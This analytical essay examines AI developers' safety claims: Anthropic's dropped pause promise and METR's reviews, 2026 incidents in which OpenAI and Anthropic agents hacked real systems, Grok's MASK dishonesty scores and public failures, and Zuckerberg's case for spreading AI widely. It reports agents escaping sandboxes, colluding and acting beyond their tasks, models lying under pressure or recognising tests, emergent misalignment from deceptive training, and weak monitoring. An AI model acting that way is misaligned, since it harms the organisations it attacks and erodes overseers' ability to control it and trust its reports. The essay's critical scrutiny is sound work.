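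The last step is deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or use it internally. Internal use is important for this threat because an AI system can speed up its developer's research without any customer having access to it. Under its current policy, Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the risk is acceptable. This gives it more discretion than a rule such as "no safeguard, no training", so its judgement matters more. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contained no binding provisions on internal use.

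### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic's original framework promised to pause training of more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped that unilateral promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

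Other developers had already made parts of their commitments conditional. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that adopting the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

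There is a reasonable argument for such conditions. A promise is not very credible if keeping it would put the company out of business, and a group of developers could in principle agree that each will stop if the others do. They would need a way to verify one another's conduct and a clear trigger for stopping, and the 2025 and 2026 frameworks provide neither. If every developer waits for its rivals to be careful, all of them can carry on without breaking their own policies. Critics who signed the MisAnthropic Statement in November 2026 objected to the February decision, among other things.

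The reasoning also weakens the claim that Anthropic will make sacrifices. If the company holds back only when its rivals do, it will lose little of its lead. Anthropic could still choose to pause alone, but outsiders would have to rely on its character rather than a rule.

### What the training delay cost

Nine months later, Anthropic did hold back alone. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said Anthropic delayed because the next generation of models needed better security around the weights and better alignment than the company then had. He said no incident had prompted the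 delay, and he described six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race.

The six-week delay may have slowed AI progress worldwide by much less than six weeks. In a December 2026 analysis of the essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's researchers are continuing with smaller experiments during the delay, and rivals can still train their own models.

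Amodei gave better security and alignment as the primary reasons for the delay, but the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure either. A six-week delay could be worthwhile if thieves could otherwise have stolen the weights. Anthropic could support its case by saying in January what it had improved and which test the model's protections had previously failed, since outsiders otherwise know only that the company waited.

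The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors don't seem to have thought the delay would do much damage, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei's essay contained other news. The same essay introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days.

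A longer record of decisions would be more informative than one delay. In October, Calvin listed things that made Anthropic look like a company in a race, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and the loss of the pause commitment. Amodei replied with a list of commercially costly decisions, including supporting California's safety law when this was politically risky, delaying the release of the Mythos model, maintaining strong biological filters, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He regards the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with real sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of these decisions.

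Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up money. But because he chose the examples, the list can't show how often the company faced such a choice and took the money instead. A fair count would have to include every occasion when Anthropic's safety staff recommended a delay or a restriction, and what management did in response.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

METR came closer than most outsiders to that kind of knowledge. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. Anthropic had just raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

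Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes that case with eight claims. The early ones are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Later claims are that, if these were wrong, monitoring and restrictions would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything the model does. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it thinks, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

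METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

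This is reassuring about Anthropic's models as of July 2026, but it doesn't much help anyone compare Anthropic with its rivals. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in this respect even if its developer is careless, so the same reasoning would apply to a rival's model with the same abilities. It also becomes less reassuring as models improve, because if capabilities rise and safeguards don't improve, there is no longer a reason to call the risk low.

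The October review was fairly light. Its three contributors worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since given evaluators much more access. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (Akinai, 2026, in the Japanese report *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access*).

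Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern for a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly. But readers have to trust METR's verdict without seeing much of the evidence behind it, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

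People also disagree about how far to trust METR. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

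METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. Several were embarrassing, and METR published the October criticisms while Anthropic still had a veto. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. METR can tell the public that a model looks dangerous, but a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator with legal powers.

### The 2026 incidents and the penalty for disclosure

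Both OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 that their agents had attacked real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes evidence that the agents had been communicating and working together before the attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) traces the problem back to May, when agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI. It complains that OpenAI only partly disclosed the problem at the end of July, and that later investigations showed it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. These writers are committed critics of the whole industry, but their sequence of events is specific enough to check.

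By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, by Fortune's count. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to the trade publication Information Age.

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by a single outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow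 task. That diagnosis is franker than the one in Anthropic's letter to Congress, which said the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked back that statement. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies.

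The number of incidents a company reports depends heavily on how hard it looks. Anthropic found its first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other case as severe, but it relied on a Claude model to look for misconduct by Claude models, which is an obvious weakness.

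A rival that never carried out such a search would have had nothing to report. The number of incidents the public hears about is the number that happened, multiplied by the share the company finds and the share of those it publishes. For example, a careful developer that has 10 incidents, finds 80 per cent of them and publishes all it finds will report 8. A careless one that has 40, finds 10 per cent and publishes half of those will report 2. Disclosure can therefore make a developer look more dangerous than a rival that had many more incidents.

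The company with the most disclosures is not necessarily the safest. Sometimes a company has little choice but to disclose an incident, because the victim or a government institute already knows what happened. Disclosures can also be incomplete. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives Anthropic credit for revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring or restrictions. That credit assumes that Anthropic did not leave out anything worse.

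How a company discloses incidents is more informative than the number of incidents. Someone comparing two developers can ask who reported each incident first, how long the people affected waited to hear about it, how the company searched for similar cases, and whether later evidence made its first account look too mild. Later evidence did make OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident look too mild, and OpenAI was slow to tell the people affected by the Medicare breach. Anthropic told the affected parties about all four of its test incidents and published its search method, but one of the four had gone unnoticed since January. Developers that have disclosed nothing can't be assessed on any of these questions, and they shouldn't be assumed to do well on them.

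### Checks that outsiders can make now

The most useful check, which takes an afternoon, is to compare a developer's current safety framework with its previous version, looking for promises that have been weakened to intentions and thresholds that moved just as a model was about to reach them. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A change like this may be a sensible correction, but the company should explain it and be able to say whether its current models would have crossed the old threshold.

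A careful reader will examine outside reviews as closely as the companies' reports, checking what the reviewers saw, whether the company could veto or redact their findings, and whether they agreed for the same reasons the company gave. In May, METR accepted the conclusion about research automation in Anthropic's February report, and in October it accepted the conclusion about misalignment in the August report. It found the evidence in both reports inadequate, which a headline such as "METR agrees that risk is low" would omit. For a comparison between companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better starting point than any company's own report because it applied one assessment to AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. It was a pilot and did not cover xAI or the Chinese developers.

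None of this can establish how likely a catastrophe is. By the rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, 20 major model releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a 15 per cent (3 in 20) chance of one at each release. To rule out a chance above 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. The models would also all have to be similarly capable, but each generation can do things the last one couldn't.

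Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so people can learn more from them. The 2026 incidents show that agents can escape environments their developers thought were secure, and that developers can take months to notice. They don't show how often an escape by a much more capable model would end in mass death.

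## Checking the claim that truth-seeking AI is safer

Musk has argued since 2023 that the safest AI is one committed to the truth. He also uses the argument against his rivals. In July 2026 he called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Part of the argument is sound, since teaching an AI to deceive people is dangerous. The other steps are weaker, and independent tests don't show that Grok is more honest than its main rivals.

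### Musk's argument

Musk makes three claims in his talks and interviews. One is that an AI forced to say false things becomes dangerous. He often illustrates this with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he tells it, HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he said that people should never force an AI to lie, even if the truth is unpleasant.

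He also claimed in his July 2023 talk that a curious AI will want to keep humanity because people are interesting. In an interview with Tucker Carlson that April, he pointed out that humans could hunt chimpanzees to extinction but try to protect their habitats instead.

Musk's case against other developers also depends on the claim that their content rules force their models to lie. His best example is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. He has warned that a powerful AI told to value diversity above everything might kill people to achieve it.

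### Whether forced falsehoods make an AI dangerous

Some research supports Musk on the first point. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an AI assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. Training a model to deceive people in one narrow area can evidently affect its behaviour more widely.

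Another experiment by the same researchers limits how far this result supports Musk's claim. They trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for example for a computer security class. That copy did not develop the same bad behavior. Since the code was equally flawed in both cases, the problem seems to have been what the training implied about the model's intentions. A content rule that a model can state openly, such as "I don't help with that", is closer to the training in which the user asked for insecure code.

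HAL's other problem was conflicting orders, for which developers already have a partial remedy. They train models to rank sources of instructions and follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. According to the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI trained that model to put xAI's safety policy above the instructions of the business deploying it, and those above the user's. This ranking depends on the model obeying a rule and does not require it to care about truth.

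The Gemini pictures were a case of a developer's rules producing falsehoods. Google paused the feature and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that was plainly wrong. But most of the content rules at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic require a model to decline certain requests. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus hasn't told the user anything false. xAI has similar rules. Its list of things Grok Code Fast 1 must not help with includes explosives, hacking, illegal drugs and biological weapons, so an objection that treats refusals as forced lies would apply to Grok as well.

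### Whether a curious AI would protect people

A standard objection is that true beliefs don't determine what an agent wants. For example, a doctor and a poisoner can agree on every fact about arsenic but have opposite aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. An AI could therefore understand the world perfectly and still have terrible goals.

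Musk has a partial answer, because curiosity is itself a goal. But xAI would then have to give its AI that goal and make sure it lasted, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this problem with Musk's plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that when testers asked Grok what it would do without any duties or constraints, it expressed a desire to explore the universe, as Musk would hope, but also desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and propagate itself. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about its goals, since the model may be imitating science fiction, but this answer does illustrate that curiosity can coexist with the ambitions that worry safety researchers most.

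Some philosophers would reply that moral truths exist and that a truth-seeking mind would discover them and act on them. This requires two controversial assumptions: that such truths exist, and that knowing them is enough to motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind. Many people do things they know are wrong, which counts against the second assumption.

Another objection is that an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as scientists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. Chimpanzees are an awkward example for Musk because they are endangered and laboratories infected them with hepatitis for decades. Shin compared Musk's idea with the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills all but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find better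 uses for the matter and energy that people need.

The best reply to this is that an AI that destroyed humanity could never get it back, and couldn't know in advance which questions it would later want to ask. A civilisation that carries on freely might also teach it things that a few captives or a simulation could not. That gives the AI a reason to leave people alone but no reason to care how they fare, since it could learn as much from people at war as from people at peace.

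Musk's case would be stronger if it relied on honesty instead of curiosity. If an AI truthfully reported its aims, its mistakes and what it had done, people could catch a bad goal before it caused much harm, even if the AI had no interest in humanity. People can already test for honesty, but other developers want it too, so it can't distinguish xAI without test results.

### Accuracy, honesty and permissiveness

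Musk and xAI use "truth-seeking" for three different properties. A model is accurate if its statements are true, honest if they match its beliefs, and permissive if it has few restrictions on content. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an honest model can repeat a mistake from its training data, and a permissive model may write a false press release as readily as a true one.

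Testers measure accuracy by asking questions with known answers and counting the errors. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, a name xAI now also uses, links truth-seeking to accuracy and to up-to-date, verifiable information. In the company's own test, Grok 4.6 made unsupported or invented claims at a rate of 1.7 per cent. The rate was 0.98 per cent for the earlier Grok 4.5, 1.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 3.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. A related measure is calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent.

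To measure permissiveness, testers need both harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests alone. Grok is not always the most permissive model by this standard. On SpaceXAI's internal hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 per cent of harmful or borderline requests, compared with 22.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, and neither model refused any harmless requests.

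Honesty is harder to measure because the tester has to know what the model believes. In practice, researchers treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing is pushing it towards another. A simpler check for agents is to compare what the agent says it did with the files it left behind. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 84 per cent on such a test, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a good result on a useful question, but the test is private and SpaceXAI designed it.

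### How MASK tests for lying

The best-known public test of honesty is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). It resembles HAL's situation because it pressures a model to say something false and checks whether it does. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes MASK as a set of 1,000 questions and defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true."

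The tester first puts the model in a situation that rewards a lie, such as working as a press officer for a company accused of fraud, and asks about the fraud. In a separate conversation without that pressure, the tester asks what the model believes. A grader then compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the number of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief but explicitly contradicts it under pressure, divided by the total number of questions. If a model contradicts its beliefs on 30 of 100 questions, avoids answering 50 and tells the truth on 20, its dishonesty rate is 30 per cent.

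The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) published MASK results that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had collected by May 2026. The table shows four of these results, along with results from two other tests on which Grok did well. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Harm score in text games | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
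| GPT-5.5 | 9.9% | 24.4 | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.1% | 20.8 | 42.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.3% | 3.9 | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% | 18.8 | 99.5% |

Grok 4.3 lied almost five times as often as GPT-5.5 and nearly three times as often as Claude. Gemini and Mistral's model lied more often than Grok, with Mistral's at a rate of 58.6 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Grok is the honest alternative to models held back by their makers' rules.

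Grok had by far the lowest harm score of the eight models tested for gratuitously harmful actions in text-based adventure games. The next lowest score was 17.2. Grok also scored close to Claude on dangerous virology questions. That column is labelled a refusal rate in the index, but lower scores count as better, so the figures must be the share of questions that a model answered. On a separate measure of deception in text games, Grok did slightly better than Claude, at 53.7 against 56.0, so its problem with honesty may depend on the setting.

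Models' scores for accuracy and honesty in the index also don't always match. Mistral's model had the second-highest score for truthfulness on TrustLLM, which includes tests for factual errors, but the worst score on MASK, which tests honesty.

MASK can favour cautious models when it is used to compare companies, because a model that declines to answer hasn't lied. Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's cheap model for programmers, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI suggested that this might be partly due to training the model to answer every request that had no clear harmful purpose. If so, fewer restrictions made the model less honest on this test, which is the opposite of what you would expect from Musk's argument.

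The other weakness is that the test can count role-play as lying. If a user asks a model to act as a dishonest press officer, the user isn't deceived when it does. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI introduced "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a part. Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate on this version was 0.67 per cent, and Grok 4.6's was 1.90 per cent. The correction is reasonable when the person who wrote the instructions also reads the answer, but less so when a business writes the instructions and the answer goes to a customer who can't see them. Neither card gives a score under the original rules or rivals' scores under the new ones, so nobody can compare 0.67 per cent with GPT-5.5's 9.9 per cent.

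### The honesty threshold that xAI dropped

For a while, xAI had a numerical limit on dishonesty. In its risk management framework of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a system only if it had a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK. This was a very loose limit for a company whose stated mission was truth-seeking.

Six days later, xAI published the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, which reported a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI acknowledged that this was worse than Grok 4's rate but didn't mention the limit. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this a violation of the framework and questioned why coding agents should be exempt from worries about loss of control. The objection is a good one, because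 an agent that edits software and reports on its own work is one of the systems whose honesty matters most.

xAI released another model, Grok 4 Fast, in September. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says customers could turn off the model's reasoning to get faster answers. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its model catalogue, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent with reasoning and 63 per cent without it, the latter also over xAI's limit.

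xAI later reported progress. Grok 4.20 had a rate of 27 per cent on a modified version of MASK, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4. xAI thought the improvement might come from better instruction-following. The same card says that this had a side effect: Grok became more willing to help with misuse when a deploying business's instructions encouraged it. The rate rose from 20 per cent for Grok 4.1 to 32 per cent. If Grok is more honest because it is more obedient, its honesty depends on who gives the orders. Grok 4.3's later score of 48.3 per cent might mean that honesty got worse again, but xAI had changed the test, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

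The December 2025 framework kept the 1-in-2 limit. The version that took effect on June 30, 2026 has no numerical limit on dishonesty and doesn't mention MASK. xAI still says it trains models against deception and measures their tendency to deceive, but it now decides whether the risk is acceptable using "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". One argument for this is that a single imperfect test shouldn't decide everything, but it also means that even a very bad MASK score wouldn't by itself break xAI's policy.

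### Altered instructions and antisemitic posts

Grok's public behaviour has caused xAI more trouble than its test scores have. In February 2025, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without permission, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing the instructions, which helps outsiders check for changes.

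These are close to the cases Musk warns about. In each, someone at xAI instructed Grok to leave something out or promote something, and it did. Even if both employees acted alone, the company had not prevented one person from changing Grok's answers to the public.

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and said that old code, active for 16 hours, had made Grok copy the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions involved told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. The episode shows that a model can become less inhibited without becoming more accurate.

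xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company had not published the customary safety report, though it did publish a model card later that summer. Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation: the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". The new model had also repeated the "MechaHitler" name when asked for its surname, because it had searched the internet and found the joke there. xAI changed the instructions to address both problems.

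xAI's explanation is believable, and it doesn't require anyone to have ordered Grok to agree with Musk. For a user, though, the result is much the same as if someone had. A similar problem appeared in November 2025, when Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts.

### Sexualised images

xAI's image generator shows what permissiveness can cost people who never use the product. In August 2025 the company launched a "spicy" mode, and journalists at The Verge reported that it produced nude images of Taylor Swift without their asking for nudity. The problem grew much larger at the turn of the year, when users began asking Grok on X to undress people in photographs. The Future of Life Institute cites an estimate of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. It also cites researchers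 who estimated that Grok had made about 3 million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children.

xAI's first response, on January 4, 2026, was to warn users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On January 15 it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The Guardian then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. In March, three teenagers brought a class action over sexual images made from their photographs.

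These failures were unrelated to an AI being forced to lie. A fake nude of a real person is itself a kind of falsehood, and stricter content rules would have prevented many of these failures.

### Independent studies of accuracy and political slant

Outside studies of Grok's accuracy are mostly unfavourable, but they are old for this field. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. Grok 3 got 94 per cent wrong, the worst result of the eight. The test covered one narrow task, and the eight tools together got more than 60 per cent wrong. In June 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts in which Grok answered questions about the war between Israel and Iran. It found that Grok gave contradictory verdicts on the same AI-generated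 video, sometimes within minutes.

The findings on political slant are more mixed. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered political questions. The respondents perceived most of the models as leaning left, and rated xAI's the furthest left after OpenAI's. The study measured how people perceived the answers, not whether they were true, and it came before xAI's changes that summer. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under different versions of its instructions and found that, by July, its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right.

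In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models treated opposing political requests equally well. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 per cent and well above GPT-5 at 89 per cent. Anthropic had no reason to flatter a rival, so this is decent evidence that Grok could be even-handed when people asked for help with an argument.

SpaceXAI measured slant in Grok 4.5 by comparing its answers to opposite framings of the same question. It found bias in 20.4 per cent of cases and called this "contained", but gave no figures for rivals, and the card for Grok 4.6 has no result for this test. xAI also tested whether a user's own beliefs changed Grok 4.20's answers. It reported that responses differed substantially in 35 per cent of paired conversations, for example when one user believed in aliens and the other didn't. Some of that difference could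 be tact, but a purely truth-seeking model should give both users much the same facts.

### Truth-seeking as a condition of federal contracts

The American government has adopted some of the same language. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

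The order doesn't set a test or a pass mark, but December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office tells agencies what to ask suppliers for. Suppliers must at least provide their acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions or the results of bias tests. Contracts must include the two principles, and a supplier that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order allows exceptions for national-security systems.

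This gives agencies some power to act after a failure but leaves a lot to their judgement beforehand. The two principles can also conflict. If the evidence on a political question mostly favours one side, a truthful answer may look partisan to the other side, and an official has to decide which principle matters more.

Grok was an early test of how strictly the government would apply the order's principles. In August 2025, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that its recent behavior violated those principles. A month later, the government's central purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each. The detailed guidance had not yet come out, so the deal doesn't show that Grok had passed a test of truthfulness.

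## Checking the claim that spreading AI widely is safer

Musk wants to build one AI that people can trust. Zuckerberg argues that no single AI could deserve everyone's trust, because people want different things, and that safety comes from giving capable AI to so many people that nobody can dominate the rest. He has good reason to worry about a few companies or governments keeping the best AI to themselves. But his account of how wide access would protect people from biological weapons is less convincing, and his concession about self-improving AI undermines much of his plan.

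### Zuckerberg's argument

In an essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg writes that "humanity is not a monoculture." He argues that any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that perfecting one system can't make the world safe, and that competing interests have to hold one another in check, as they do in a democracy.

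The premise is true, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. No constitution suits everyone either, and people who disagree about almost everything else still don't want to die in a pandemic. Developers can try to stop their models from helping to cause one without first settling how people should live.

Zuckerberg supports the argument with thought experiments that compare one person owning a superintelligence with everyone owning one. His example of the superintelligent lawyer works because a trial has two sides, a judge and fixed rules, so the merits decide the case when the lawyers are evenly matched. But people with the same model don't necessarily get the same help from it. Meta plans to auction extra computing power, so a rich company could have its AI lawyer work on a case for far longer than its opponent could afford.

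The cybersecurity example has the same form. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses. This contest has no judge to keep it fair, so the result depends on whether defenders fix the weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Neither example covers the arrangement that most of Zuckerberg's opponents favour, in which several companies hold the best models under some public supervision. He addresses it elsewhere, saying that the "most dangerous scenario" for control over AI is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even for responsible reasons. Nobody else would then have a system able to check theirs.

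*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, supports this worry. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. One risk factor it identifies is exclusive access to the most useful capabilities, which a company's leaders could have before any public release. But it also suggests giving several independent institutions access to the same capabilities, which is a milder remedy than giving everyone the model. The danger also depends on how long access stays exclusive. A laboratory that spends two months testing a model before release creates much less of it than one that uses the model in secret for two years.

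Zuckerberg also claims that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals. Wide use is poor evidence of that, because billions of people use social media without knowing how it chooses what they see. They would have even more trouble spotting a flaw that appeared only in rare situations. If most of the agents were copies of one Meta model, they would share the flaw, and people could not rely on them to catch it in one another.

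*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports similar doubts from two critics. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

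### Open weights, cheap access and competition

Lane's objection shows why "spreading AI" needs a more exact definition. A company can spread AI by publishing its model's weights, selling cheap access to a model it keeps closed, or competing with other developers for the same customers, and each of these reduces a different kind of power.

| | What people gain | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
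| Open weights | A copy they can run, study and alter | Set the licence, and keep the next model closed |
| Cheap access to a closed model | Use of a model they couldn't afford to build or run | Monitor use, change the rules, raise the price or cut people off |
| Competition among developers | Somewhere else to go | Anything its rivals also do |

A newspaper that fears a government will order AI companies to cut it off needs open weights. A student with an old phone is better served by a free app, since the largest open models won't run on it. A hospital negotiating a contract mainly needs to have several suppliers.

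Progress on one of these can set back another. If two billion people use Meta's agent for free, AI is widespread, but Meta has become more powerful. Zuckerberg says he wants a fully private mode that even Meta can't see into, which would limit that power. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that when he published the essay, Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction people had with its existing assistant, though it had recently added an incognito mode.

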